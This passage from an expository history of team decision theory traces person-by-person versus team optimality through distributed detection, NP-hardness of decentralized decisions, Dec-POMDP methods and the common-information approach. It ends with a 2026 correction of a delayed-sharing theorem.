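Meetings are a good example for this subject. Two people who both go to the second-best place are in the same position as the pair at (B, B) in the two-by-two table. The information structure is also easy to vary. The team is static if each person knows only their own circumstances, and dynamic if one of them can see which way the other has set off. In the dynamic case, the other's choice of direction is also a signal.

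The tutorial's contribution was teaching, mainly about who knows what in a team. It did not introduce person-by-person optimality, which Radner had named and analysed by 1962 and Ho had used in his 1972 paper with Chu.

Malikopoulos's paper is an example of the later habit of citing Ho's tutorial for person-by-person optimality. Malikopoulos describes how to improve one member's strategy at a time until no member can do better alone, and cites the tutorial for calling the result person-by-person optimal. The same paragraph cites a 1972 volume in honour of Marschak, edited by McGuire and Radner, for the fact that such a result need not be best for the team. Malikopoulos also credits Marschak and Radner with establishing the theory of static teams. The paper thus cites Ho for a convenient explanation and does not claim that Ho invented the concept, but a reader who follows only that reference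 could easily think so.

Other authors have described the history more clearly. Abram and colleagues, writing two years after the tutorial, traced team problems to Marschak in 1955 and the first analytical results to Radner. In *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming* (2025), Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin name Marschak and Radner as the founders and list Ho and Chu's paper and Ho's tutorial among the early contributions.

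Abram and colleagues credit the concept correctly but misapply it. For static teams in general, they suggest guessing a set of strategies and adjusting them until each is the best response to the others, and they state that such a set "is optimal". It is guaranteed only to be person-by-person optimal, and the shipyard's poorer plan also meets their condition.

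## 1981 to 2012: teams that choose among finitely many actions

Radner's theorem does not cover a manager who can only accept or reject an order, because the cost cannot be differentiated with respect to a choice between two actions. Restricting a team to such choices can make a plan person-by-person optimal even if it would not be under the same cost when members can choose any real number.

Suppose two members who observe nothing share the cost

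4(u1 − u2)² + (u1 + u2 − 2)².

The cost is smooth and strictly convex, with a minimum of 0 at (1, 1). If the members may choose any numbers, this is the only person-by-person optimal pair. From (0, 0), where the cost is 4, member 1 alone can lower it to 3.2 by moving to 0.4. Member 2 can then lower it further, and their alternating moves approach (1, 1). If only 0 and 1 are available, either member's only move from (0, 0) raises the cost to 5, so (0, 0) is also person-by-person optimal.

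Randomising makes the choice continuous again but doesn't help. If member i chooses 1 with probability pi, the expected cost is 4 + p1 + p2 − 6p1p2. The product term makes this function non-convex, and at (0, 0) neither member can lower the cost by raising their own probability.

Many practical teams choose among finitely many actions. *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces* (de Waal and van Schuppen, 2000) gives the example of a network of computers in which each machine decides whether to run a new task itself or pass it to another, with no option in between.

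### Two sensors that answer separately

The best-studied team of this sort uses several sensors to detect something. Tenney and Sandell (1981) formulated this as a team problem in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*. They had presented a shorter version at a conference the previous December (Tenney and Sandell, 1980).

In the simplest case, the true hypothesis is +1 or −1, each with probability one half. Each of two members, i = 1, 2, receives a measurement yi and answers +1 or −1 without hearing from the other. The loss is 0 if both are right, 1 if one is wrong, and k > 2 if both are wrong. The measurements are conditionally independent, meaning that given the true hypothesis, one gives no information about the other. This holds, for example, if both sensors pick up a known signal with independent noise.

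Member 1's best response follows in four steps:

1. Fix member 2's rule, and let e(H) be the probability that member 2 answers wrongly when hypothesis H is true.
2. If H is true, the expected cost is e(H) when member 1 is right and (1 − e(H)) + k × e(H) when member 1 is wrong. A mistake by member 1 therefore adds 1 + (k − 2) × e(H).
3. Because of conditional independence, y1 changes how likely member 1 thinks each hypothesis is, but it does not change e(H).
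4. Member 1 should answer +1 if the probability of +1 given y1, times the price of a mistake when +1 is true, exceeds the same product for −1. With equal prior probabilities, Bayes' rule turns this into

f(y1 | +1) / f(y1 | −1) > [1 + (k − 2) × e(−1)] / [1 + (k − 2) × e(+1)],

where f is the probability density of the measurement.

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly y1 favours +1. The right side is a fixed number that depends only on member 2's rule. Each member therefore compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold, and the best value for that threshold depends on the other member's threshold. If k were 2, the penalties for the two mistakes would add up, the right side would be 1, and each member could ignore the other's rule.

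In *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis credits Tenney and Sandell with the first proof that thresholds are optimal. He extends the argument to many sensors that send short messages to a fusion centre, which makes the final decision. He warns that even under an optimal plan, a sensor's message may be a poor guess at the truth, because it is chosen to be useful in combination with the other messages.

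### A cost of 2.78 that neither sensor can lower

Let each measurement be the true value, +1 or −1, plus independent normal noise with variance 1, and let k = 100. The likelihood ratio is then exp(2y1), so member 1 answers +1 when y1 is above some number t1. If member 2 uses the threshold t2, the best choice is

t1 = ½ × ln{[1 + 98Φ(−t2 − 1)] / [1 + 98Φ(t2 − 1)]},

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

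If t2 = 0, the two probabilities are equal and the formula gives t1 = 0. The same holds for member 2, so the pair (0, 0) is person-by-person optimal. Each sensor is wrong with probability Φ(−1), about 0.159. Exactly one is wrong with probability 0.267 and both are wrong with probability 0.0252, so the expected cost is 0.267 + 2.517 = 2.784.

Suppose that member 1 always answers +1 and member 2 always answers −1, whatever they measure. Under either hypothesis one of them is right and the other wrong, so the cost is exactly 1. This is better than using the zero thresholds, which make both members wrong one time in forty, at a cost of 100 each time.

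The constant answers are not the best plan either, because each member can improve on them by giving a different answer when the evidence is overwhelming.

| Member 1 answers +1 if | Member 2 answers +1 if | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| y1 > 0 | y2 > 0 | 2.784 |
| y1 > 0.1 | y2 > 0 | 2.804 |
| y1 > 0.1 | y2 > −0.1 | 2.767 |
| always | never | 1 |
| y1 > −2.30 | never | 0.976 |
| y1 > −2.30 | y2 > 2.22 | 0.946 |
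| y1 > −2.21 | y2 > 2.21 | 0.945 |
| One person sees both measurements and gives both answers | | 0.701 |

The pair of thresholds at zero is a saddle point whenever k is above about 14, because moving one threshold away from zero raises the cost while moving the two apart lowers it. Tsitsiklis thought it conceivable that person-by-person optimal thresholds are not even locally optimal, and this pair is an example.

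A team that starts at exactly zero stays there when its members take turns, but any disturbance would lead it away from this saddle. If member 2's threshold drifted to 0.1, member 1's best reply would be −0.14, member 2 would respond by moving further up, and the thresholds would move apart until they reached ±2.21.

In this example the person-by-person conditions are enough to find the best plan, because they have only three solutions: (0, 0), (−2.21, 2.21) and (2.21, −2.21). An optimal plan exists and must be one of these, and the last two are team-optimal.

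The best plan gives the sensors different rules, even though they are identical and the cost treats them alike. Tsitsiklis takes this point from Tenney and Sandell's work and admits that the cost is somewhat artificial. Counterexamples also exist when the cost depends only on whether the team's final decision is right, although numerical experiments suggest that a common threshold then often loses little or nothing.

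Threshold rules can be suboptimal when the measurements are not conditionally independent. In an example from Tsitsiklis, two sensors see the same number, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each sends one bit to a fusion centre that also has information of its own. Larger numbers favour one hypothesis more strongly. If one sensor reports whether the number is in {1, 2} and the other whether it is in {1, 3}, the centre can work out the number exactly. The second sensor's rule is not a threshold. Two thresholds would divide the four numbers into at most three groups, so the centre could not always identify the number.

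### NP-hardness

Conditional independence greatly reduces the search because only threshold rules need to be compared. If each of two sensors has 20 possible measurements, there are 21 threshold rules per sensor and 441 pairs to compare. Without the restriction to thresholds, each sensor has 2^20 rules, and there are about 1.1 trillion pairs.

Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, proved that finding the two strategies with the lowest expected cost for a two-member team is NP-hard. Each member has a finite list of observations and actions, and the problem is given by a table with the probability of every pair of observations and a table of whole-number costs. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Unless all such problems are also quick to solve, no method can in general find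 the best strategies in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tables. The problem is NP-hard even if each member has two actions and every cost is 0 or 1.

The proof uses a two-member detection team in which each pair of observations has one correct answer, yes or no. Each member sends one bit, and the centre answers yes only if both bits are 1. The problem is to decide whether some pair of rules keeps the probability of a wrong answer at or below a given number. Someone who saw both observations would never be wrong, so the problem is hard only because the information is divided.

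Tsitsiklis and Athans show that a fast method for this team would also solve a logic puzzle known to be hard, maximum 2-satisfiability. The puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each about two of them, such as "a or not b". It asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies at least a given number of clauses. The translation works as follows:

1. A rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each observation is the same thing as an assignment of true or false to a list of variables.
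2. A clause can involve any two variables, but each decision in the team belongs to one member. Both members therefore get copies of every variable, in the form of three observations each.
3. The probabilities of these observations are such that only two settings of the six decisions have the lowest error, 35 units. One stands for "true" and the other for "false". Every other setting has an error of at least 37 units.
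4. Each clause becomes one more pair of observations, with a probability so small that all the clauses together weigh less than one unit.

The best rules must therefore keep the copies consistent and then satisfy as many clauses as possible, which solves the puzzle.

Members can find a person-by-person optimal plan by taking turns, each changing their rule only when this lowers the cost. They must eventually stop, because there are finitely many plans and none can recur. Tsitsiklis and Athans suggest that such plans are relatively easy to find, and that the difficulty is the lack of a simple test for whether one is also team-optimal. They also conclude that, for any conditions every optimal plan must satisfy, either a very large number of plans will satisfy them or it will be hard to find any that do.

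The problem can be hard even when there is no cost to minimise. In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had asked whether two distant agents can reach compatible decisions without communicating. A table lists the acceptable pairs of decisions for each pair of observations, and the agents need rules that always produce an acceptable pair. Deciding whether such rules exist is easy for two agents with two options each, but hard if one of them has a third option or if a third agent joins. It is also easy if one agent's observation always reveals the other's, which resembles the nested information that made Ho and Chu's teams tractable.

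The finite results also explain some of the difficulty with continuous teams. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, proved that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is as hard as the logic puzzle, and concluded that this was why attempts to solve Witsenhausen's problem by computer had failed.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as the problem grows, so a particular team may still be easy. Small teams can also be hard, for reasons unrelated to size. Papastavrou, Pothiawala and Athans (1989), in *Designing an Organization in a Hypothesis Testing Framework*, note that the travelling salesman problem is trivial with four or five cities, whereas detection is difficult even for a team of two or three. They had expected, for instance, that the more accurate of two sensors should always make the final decision, but found cases in which the less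 accurate one should. In their numerical example, one sensor advises the other. Allowing the adviser to send one of two messages lowers the probability of error by 17 per cent compared with no advice. Allowing a third message lowers it by a further 4 per cent, and sending the whole measurement lowers it by another 3.

### Costs that limit where a better plan can be

De Waal and van Schuppen looked for a substitute for convexity when actions are whole numbers. They used multimodularity, a property that Hajek had studied. For a cost that depends on two actions, it amounts to two requirements:

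- The cost of raising one member's action by 1 never falls when the other member's action rises.
- Raising a member's own action increases the cost of their next step at least as much as raising the other member's action does.

A cost function meets both requirements if it is the sum of a convex function of u1, a convex function of u2 and a convex function of u1 + u2. One can check the requirements by comparing neighbouring entries in a table of costs.

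Multimodularity does not make person-by-person optimality sufficient, but it shows where a better plan must be. Suppose that two computers should together process four tasks, at a cost of

20(u1 + u2 − 4)² + u1² + 3u2².

| Tasks for computer 1 | Tasks for computer 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 28 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |

All four plans are person-by-person optimal, since a computer that changes its number alone leaves a task undone or does one too many. De Waal and van Schuppen prove that any two strictly person-by-person optimal plans have the same total. The team therefore only has to try moving one task from one computer to the other, and if neither direction lowers the cost, the plan is optimal over all plans. Starting from (1, 3), the team moves to (2, 2) and then to (3, 1).

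Hajek had shown that a multimodular cost extends to a convex function of real numbers. But the extension consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so Radner's theorem does not apply.

De Waal and van Schuppen then add private information, with three equally likely states. Member 1 cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and member 2 cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Each member has two possible observations, so a plan consists of four whole numbers. A plan has 80 neighbours if each number may change by at most 1. When the cost is multimodular in every state and the plan is strictly person-by-person optimal, only 12 of these neighbours can also be strictly person-by-person optimal. In all 12, one member's numbers rise or stay the same while the other's fall or stay the same. If none of the 12 has a lower cost, the plan is team-optimal.

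The proof that narrows the search also works for two members with more observations, but the list of neighbours to check has to be worked out again for each information structure. De Waal and van Schuppen did not know what form the result would take for three members.

### Members who change together

In *Team Theory and Person-by-Person Optimization with Binary Decisions* (2012), Bauso and Pesenti study teams of any size in which each member chooses 0 or 1. The cost is a sum of terms bi × xi for single members and aij × xi × xj for pairs, and no two plans have the same cost. Members have no private observations, but the model covers every two-member team with yes-or-no actions and finitely many observations, because each observation of each member can be treated as a separate decision.

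For the shipyard, let a and b be 1 if West accepts at the high and the low price, and let c and d be the same for East. The expected cost is

−5.5a − 4.5b − 9.5c − 0.5d + 3.75(a + b)(c + d).

One-at-a-time improvement reaches the team optimum from every starting point if and only if there is just one person-by-person optimal plan. Bauso and Pesenti know of no quick way to check this in general, and even when it holds, the number of turns may grow exponentially. They therefore offer a stronger condition that is easy to check. It uses the largest and smallest changes in cost that can result from switching each decision from 0 to 1. If both have the same sign, the same choice is best for that decision whatever the others do. If this is true of every decision, the plan made of these choices is the only person-by-person optimal one, and the team finds it in at most one round.

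In the shipyard, accepting a high Eastern price changes the cost by −9.5 + 3.75(a + b), which is between −9.5 and −2, so East should always accept it. The other three changes can have either sign, so the condition settles one of the four decisions. Accepting a high Western price, for example, changes the cost by anything from −5.5 to 2.

Bauso and Pesenti also consider teams in which groups of m members change their decisions together. A plan that no group of m can improve is what Detwarasiti and Shachter call m-stable. To test whether such a plan is team-optimal, first relabel the options so that every member chooses 1 under it. The plan is the best possible if it meets two conditions:

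1. No change by m − 1 or fewer members lowers the cost.
2. For every group of m members, switching the whole group from 0 to 1 lowers the cost whatever the other members do.

The proof depends on how many members choose 0 in any other plan. If at least m do, some group of m can lower the cost by switching to 1. If fewer do, the first condition implies that the cost falls when they all switch to 1. Either way the plan is not optimal, and a team that keeps improving in groups of m cannot get stuck at it.

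With the cost x1 + x2 − 3x3 − 5x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3, the plan (0, 0, 1) has a cost of −3, and no member can lower it alone. The plan (1, 1, 1) has a cost of −4. It is team-optimal because no single change improves it and switching any pair from 0 to 1 lowers the cost by at least 1, whatever the third member chooses. In a larger example with five members, starting from all zeros, changing one member at a time stops at a cost of −3, while changing members in pairs reaches the optimum of −23 in three changes.

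The second condition requires one calculation per group. With 20 members there are 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 184,756 groups of ten, so the test is practical only for small m. Checking only small groups may also miss improvements that require a larger group to switch together. Suppose the cost is 2 for each member who chooses 1, minus 3 for each pair who both do. Starting from all zeros, where the cost is 0, one member switching raises the cost to 2 and two switching together raise it to 1, but three switching together lower it to −3.

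That last cost is submodular, which here means that every pair term is zero or negative, so one member choosing 1 makes 1 more attractive to the others. Bauso and Pesenti consider submodular teams in which each member's best response is to choose 1 exactly when enough others do. Their claim that one-at-a-time improvement then reaches the team optimum if everyone starts at 1 is not correct in general. Under the cost 4x1 + 5x2 − 7x1x2, each of two members does best to choose 1 exactly when the other does. The team stays at (1, 1), which has a cost of 2, because either member switching alone would raise the cost to 4 or 5. But (0, 0) has a cost of 0. Their proof adds up the increases in cost from each member switching alone, which counts the shared term −7 twice.

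A weaker statement holds for every submodular cost. If all members start at 1 and improve their choices one at a time, they stop at a plan where each member chooses 1 if they do so in any person-by-person optimal plan. If they all start at 0, they stop at a plan where each member chooses 1 only if they do so in every such plan. The team optimum lies between these two plans, so if the two are the same, that plan is optimal. If they differ, the team can still find the optimum in polynomial time by using a submodular minimisation algorithm to choose all the decisions jointly.

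The shipyard's cost becomes submodular if East's variables record rejections instead of acceptances. One extreme is then for West to accept everything and East to reject everything. East can improve on this by accepting the high price, which gives the yard its best plan, earning 12. At the other extreme, West rejects everything and East accepts everything. That plan earns 10, and neither West nor East can improve it alone.

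## 1978 to 2026: person-by-person reasoning as a method

Most control problems last for many steps, and a controller that remembers everything has more data to act on at each step. Engineers apply person-by-person reasoning to these problems in two ways. They prove that a member can ignore part of their data, which then also holds for the team's best plan. They also search for a plan by improving one member's strategy at a time, but this search can stop at a plan that is only person-by-person optimal.

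### Data that a member can ignore

Both uses begin by fixing the strategies of all members but one. If the remaining member forgets nothing, they face an ordinary single-controller problem, for which the theory is well developed. They can then look for an **information state**, a summary of their data that is enough to predict the next payoff and the next summary for each possible action. They can act on this summary alone without reducing the expected payoff. In the LQG case, the Kalman filter's estimate is such a summary.

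In the 2014 paper *Decentralized stochastic control*, Mahajan and Mannan apply person-by-person reasoning to two devices that share a radio channel. At each step a packet may arrive at a device, which can store only one and drops any that arrive while it is full. The channel switches at random between idle and busy. A transmission succeeds, and earns a reward, if the channel is idle and the other device is silent. Every attempt has a cost.

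Each device sees its own buffer. After each step both devices learn which of them transmitted and, if either did, whether the channel was idle. They therefore have a shared record of past transmissions, and each also remembers everything that has ever been in its own buffer. But a device needs to know only what is in its buffer now:

1. Fix any strategy for device 2. Device 1 then has to predict device 2's transmissions, the state of the channel and its own future buffer.
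2. Device 2's transmissions depend on the shared record and on the history of its own buffer.
3. Packets arrive at the two devices independently, and the buffers affect each other only through transmissions, which are in the shared record. Given that record, the old contents of buffer 1 therefore reveal nothing about buffer 2.
4. Device 1's next buffer depends on its present buffer, the new arrival and the transmissions, so the old contents do not help there either.
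5. Device 1 therefore has a best response that uses only the shared record and its present buffer. This is true whatever strategy device 2 uses.

At the tenth time step, a buffer may have up to 1,024 possible histories, which device 1 can reduce to two cases, full or empty. The third step of the argument requires the arrivals to be independent. If the same packets arrived at both devices, the past contents of one buffer would be evidence about the other, and device 1 might benefit from remembering them.

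The reasoning so far concerns only one device's best response, but a short argument extends it to the team optimum:

1. Take any team-optimal pair of strategies (g1, g2).
2. Replace g1 with a best response to g2 that ignores old buffer contents. The expected result cannot get worse.
3. Replace g2 with a best response to device 1's new strategy that also ignores old contents. Again the result cannot get worse.
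4. Since the original pair was team-optimal, the result cannot have improved either. The new pair is therefore team-optimal, and both its strategies have the simpler form.

Some other team-optimal pair may still use the old contents, but the team loses nothing by not considering it.

The simplification has to work against every strategy the other members might use. In Witsenhausen's counterexample, the best response to a linear rule is linear, so a member who faces a linear rule can ignore nonlinear responses. But the best response to a nonlinear rule need not be linear, so this doesn't show that some linear plan is team-optimal. In the third step above, the argument would fail if device 2's simplification were valid only against some of device 1's strategies.

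### Taking turns

The other use of the idea is to have members take turns choosing their best strategy while the others' strategies stay fixed, as in the two-member static team and Witsenhausen's problem. The expected cost never rises, because a member can always keep their present strategy, but the process may stop at a plan that only a joint change could improve.

Computer scientists have applied person-by-person reasoning to the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a model of cooperating agents who act over several steps on their own partial observations. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, describe the Dec-POMDP as a model for settings where explicit communication is impossible.

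In 2003 Nair, Tambe and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP). One version tries every strategy for the member whose turn it is. The other finds the best response by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and so avoids listing whole strategies. They found analytically that dynamic programming could be exponentially faster, and confirmed the advantage in experiments that compared the two versions with each other and with a brute-force search for the team optimum.

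Their test problem has become a standard one. Two members face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step each member opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. If both listen, each independently hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. If anyone opens a door, the tiger and treasure are again equally likely to be behind either door, and whatever the members hear at that step is noise. Neither learns what the other did or heard. The payoffs are:

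| What the members do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure's door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One listens, the other finds the treasure | 9 |
| One listens, the other finds the tiger | −101 |

If the problem lasts three steps, a strategy specifies an action for the start, one for each possible sound at the first step, and one for each possible sequence of two sounds over the first two steps. That makes seven choices among three actions, so each member has 2,187 strategies and the team has about 4.8 million pairs of strategies. With four steps, it has about 200 trillion.

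If both members start by always listening, taking turns works well:

| Turn | Who changes | New strategy | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Both always listen | −6 |
| 1 | Member 1 | Listen twice, then open the other door if both sounds came from the same side | −0.28 |
| 2 | Member 2 | The same | 5.19 |

The final figure is the team optimum for three steps. Suppose instead that both members start by opening the left door every time. This earns −15 per step on average, or −45 in total. If member 2 alone listens, the average is −46 per step, and if member 2 alone opens the right door, it is −100. Member 2 cannot gain by gathering information first, because member 1 keeps opening a door and everything member 2 hears is noise. The same is true of member 1, so the plan is person-by-person optimal and the method stops where it started, 50 points below the optimum. A team that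 uses this kind of search should therefore try several starting points and keep the best result, although this does not guarantee the optimum.

In each turn, the member who is choosing has to track both the tiger's position and what the other member has heard, because that determines what the other will do next. The unknown state of the single-controller problem therefore includes the other member's private data.

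Mahajan and Mannan explain a further difficulty in problems without a last step. A single controller can often use the same rule at every step in such problems, but a member of a team faces an unchanging problem only if the others' rules stay the same and the data they act on do not keep growing. The usual remedy is to require every member to use a fixed rule and then solve one dynamic programme per member, each of which depends on the others' rules. The solution may fall short of the team optimum because another set of fixed rules, or a set of rules that change over time, may be better. Mahajan and Mannan note that papers in the 1980s, including one by Teneketzis and Yu-Chi Ho, used such linked programmes for sensors that decide when to stop measuring and announce a conclusion.

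### A coordinator who hands out rules

A single dynamic programme for the whole team would have to rest on data that every member has, because each member must be able to follow it. But if the members acted only on shared data, they would waste what they know privately. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis resolved this conflict with the **common-information approach**, in which the programme chooses rules for using private data instead of choosing actions. As Mahajan and Mannan describe it, the method has five steps:

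1. Divide each member's data into the part that all members have and will keep, called the common information, and a private remainder.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information and remembers all of it. At each step the coordinator gives every member a rule that turns their private data into an action.
3. Check that nothing has changed. If a member's strategy is g(common, private), the coordinator can reproduce it by handing out the rule g(common, ·) once the common part is known. Conversely, any plan for the coordinator gives each member a strategy. The best results with and without a coordinator are therefore the same.
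4. Treat the coordinator as a single controller with a perfect memory. The information state is the joint probability of the system's state and everybody's private data, given the common information.
5. Work out, for each possible set of probabilities, which combination of rules gives the best total of present and expected future payoffs.

The coordinator does not have to exist, because every member has the common information and can do the coordinator's calculation, then apply their own rule.

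In the radio example, both uses of person-by-person reasoning are compatible with this method, and the first, discarding data, prepares the problem for it. Each device's private data grow without limit until it discards the old contents of its buffer. After that, its only private information is whether its buffer is full. A device with an empty buffer cannot transmit, so a rule only has to state what a device with a full buffer does, and the coordinator has four combinations of rules to compare.

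A one-step example shows why comparing all four joint choices is better than optimising one device at a time. Suppose device 1 certainly has a packet, device 2 has one with probability 0.6, and the channel is idle with probability 0.75. A successful transmission adds 1 to the reward and each attempt subtracts 0.1.

| Rule for device 1 if full | Rule for device 2 if full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
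| Transmit | Stay silent | 0.65 |
| Stay silent | Transmit | 0.39 |
| Transmit | Transmit | 0.14 |
| Stay silent | Stay silent | 0 |

The second row is person-by-person optimal. If device 1 also starts to transmit, the two often collide, and if device 2 stops, nobody transmits. The coordinator can change both rules at once, so it chooses the first row.

Over many steps, the coordinator needs three probabilities: that device 1 has a packet, that device 2 has a packet, and that the channel is busy. These change as the devices act. If device 1's rule is to transmit whenever it has a packet, both devices can infer from its silence that its buffer was empty. If it transmits and fails, both know that it still has the packet.

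Mahajan and Mannan solved the resulting programme numerically. Packets arrive with probability 0.3, the channel stays in its current state with probability 0.75, a successful transmission has a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. Under the best plan, only the device more likely to have a packet may transmit in most situations. When the penalty for each attempt is 0.1, the plan sometimes lets both transmit, but only if at least one was known to be empty one step earlier. When the penalty is 0.3, both devices stay silent for one step after finding the channel busy, and when it is 0.4, they stay silent for two.

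These pauses match a calculation of immediate cost. The probability that the channel is idle is 0.25 one step after it was busy, then 0.375, then 0.4375, so an attempt first becomes worth its immediate cost after one silent step in one case and after two in the other. On this measure, an attempt at a cost of 0.5 would never be worth it, because the probability approaches 0.5 but never reaches it. Yet in the best plan a device tries again after three or more silent steps. An attempt also reveals the state of the channel, and if the channel is idle, the next attempt has a 0.75 chance of finding it idle too.

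The cost of the method is that the number of rules grows much faster than the number of actions. Suppose that two members share all their data after a delay, and that each measurement and each action is a single bit. Someone who knew everything would choose among four pairs of actions at each step. The coordinator has to choose a rule for every possible series of unshared measurements:

| Delay in steps | Private series per member | Rules per member | Pairs of rules |
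|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | about 4.3 billion |

The coordinator must make this comparison for every set of probabilities that might arise. In a Dec-POMDP the members may never share anything, so the private series grow at every step. In *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues report that each step of the equivalent single-player problem has double-exponential complexity, because all the members' decisions are entangled. They show how to disentangle them when the members share information hierarchically. Finding the team optimum is already NP-hard with a single step, so no reformulation is likely to make the general problem easy.

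Nayyar and Teneketzis (2019) built a similar decomposition for general sequential teams. It uses common knowledge, which is what all members know, all know that the others know, and so on.

### Delayed sharing beyond one step

The best test of these methods is a team whose members share all their measurements and actions after a fixed delay of n steps. At time t, every member knows all measurements and actions up to time t − n. Each member's private data are their own measurements and actions since then. Ho and Chu showed that linear strategies are optimal in the LQG case when the delay is one step. The general problem is also relatively easy with a one-step delay, but it becomes difficult with a delay of two.

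The shared data grow at every step, so a team needs a summary of them. In 1971 Witsenhausen asserted that, for any delay, the members could replace the shared data with the probabilities of the system's state at the time those data end, and act on these probabilities and their own private data. Charalambous and Stavrou write in *Simplified Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs with Delayed Sharing Information Patterns* that the assertion is correct for a delay of one step. In 1978 Varaiya and Walrand gave a counterexample for a delay of two steps.

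A small example, different from theirs, shows what goes wrong. A hidden bit x is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes, and the delay is two steps.

- At time 0 a member takes a reading of x, which is right with probability 0.8.
- At time 1 member 2 takes a second, independent reading that is equally reliable.
- At time 2 member 1 sets a switch to 0 or 1, and the team pays 1 if the switch differs from x. Member 1 knows the first reading but not the second.
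- At time 3 member 2 has to name the position of the switch, and the team pays 1 if member 2 is wrong. Member 2 has not yet seen what member 1 did.

Member 1's best rule is to copy the first reading, which is wrong a fifth of the time. Member 2 knows that reading by time 3, so it can always name the switch's position. The expected cost is 0.2.

Now suppose that member 2 keeps only the probabilities of x. If the readings agree, x probably equals both of them, and member 2 can work out where the switch is. If they disagree, the probability that x is 1 is one half whether the readings were 1 and then 0 or 0 and then 1. Member 1 sets the switch differently in these two cases, so member 2 has to guess its position. The readings disagree 32 per cent of the time, so guessing adds 0.16 and the expected cost rises to 0.36. Member 1 could make the switch predictable by always setting it to 1, but the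 expected cost would then be 0.5.

The shared data are therefore evidence about the system, and they also determined the rules that the other members used during the steps not yet reported. With a delay of one step, the second role disappears because everyone knows all the earlier actions and the only private data are the latest measurements. The probabilities of the present state are then enough to predict those measurements.

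The common-information approach gives a correct summary for any delay. The summary is the joint probability distribution of the present state and everyone's private data, given the shared data and the rules used so far. In the example, the present state includes the switch's position. Everyone knows that member 1's rule was to copy the first reading, so the summary gives that position with certainty. Mahajan and Mannan list two special cases of the approach as delayed sharing and periodic sharing, in which the members pool all their data every k steps. Mrani-Zentar and Yüksel (2024) studied one-step delay and periodic sharing when states, measurements and actions may be continuous.

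### Malikopoulos's claim and its correction

Mahajan and Mannan conclude that a designer must choose between solving one dynamic programme per member over actions, which gives only person-by-person optimality, and solving a single programme for the whole team over rules, which gives the team optimum. Malikopoulos's *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (preprint 2021, journal publication 2023) claimed to avoid this choice for teams with delayed sharing.

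The model has a state that evolves with the members' actions and random disturbances, and each member measures the state with noise. The disturbances, the noise and the initial state are independent. Members remember their own data and receive everyone else's after n steps, and the random variables have probability densities. Malikopoulos first solves the problem for a "manager" who plans for the whole team. He then fixes the strategies of all members but one, and the remaining member solves a dynamic programme over their own actions. The member's information state is the probability distribution of the system's state, given the shared data and the member's private data. The final theorem is that the members' separate solutions are the same as the manager's.

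If that were right, person-by-person optimality would guarantee team-optimality for a large class of dynamic teams, whatever the shape of the cost. There is good reason to doubt this even before examining the proof. In general, a set of strategies that solves every member's programme is guaranteed only to be person-by-person optimal, like the plan in which both members keep opening the left door.

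The manager's information is also a problem. In the theorem as reproduced by Charalambous, Guvercin and Djouadi (2026) in *Comments and Corrections on the DP Equations*, the manager's probabilities depend on all members' private data as well as the shared data. The static team with normal observations, used earlier to illustrate Radner's theorem, is a one-step case of the model. Its members cannot lower the expected cost below 0.600, while someone who sees both observations can reach 0.556. A manager with everyone's private data therefore does strictly better than the members, so the two solutions cannot be the same.

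In May 2026, Charalambous and colleagues found the main error in the derivation of the member's information state. At each time step, member 1 receives older data from member 2 and has to update the probabilities. The proof assumes that these data add nothing to what member 1 already knew about the state. But with two members and a one-step delay, the data include member 2's measurement of that same state.

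Suppose, for example, that the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each measurement is independently right with probability 0.8. If member 1 has measured 1, the probability that member 2 also measured 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the state is known to be 1, that probability is 0.8. The proof is wrong because it relies on these two probabilities being equal.

They also found that the proposed summary fails as an information state. Its update formula uses the complete shared and private data as well as the old summary, so a member who kept only the summary could not update it. With a single member, the formula should reduce to the standard formula for updating a controller's beliefs, which needs only the old beliefs, the latest action and the new measurement, but it does not. Finally, one side of the dynamic programming equation depends only on the summary, while the other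 depends on all the data. They conclude that the theorem and several results that rely on it are invalid.

The corrected equations add the joint probabilities of the state and the other members' private data, which the tiger problem already required. Each member needs these probabilities because the others' private data determine how they will act. The probabilities depend on the member's own past actions but not on the strategy behind them, just as in a problem with one controller. Each step minimises over actions, so the team doesn't have to search over decision rules.

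A set of strategies that solves all the corrected equations is guaranteed only to be person-by-person optimal, and solving the equations does not determine whether a better set exists. Charalambous and Stavrou derived a simpler version, which they presented at the European Control Conference in July 2026. They use a change of probabilities, like the one described for Witsenhausen's counterexample, under which the measurements are independent of one another and of the state. Their result also guarantees only person-by-person optimality.

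Under the corrected equations, members also cannot discard the shared record. A member's best action depends on the joint probabilities, the private data and the whole shared record, because the other members' rules may use any part of that record. The record grows at every step, and Charalambous and colleagues are looking for a further summary to replace it, which would require two more dynamic programming equations.

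## 1982 to 2026: weaker conditions, static reductions and very large teams

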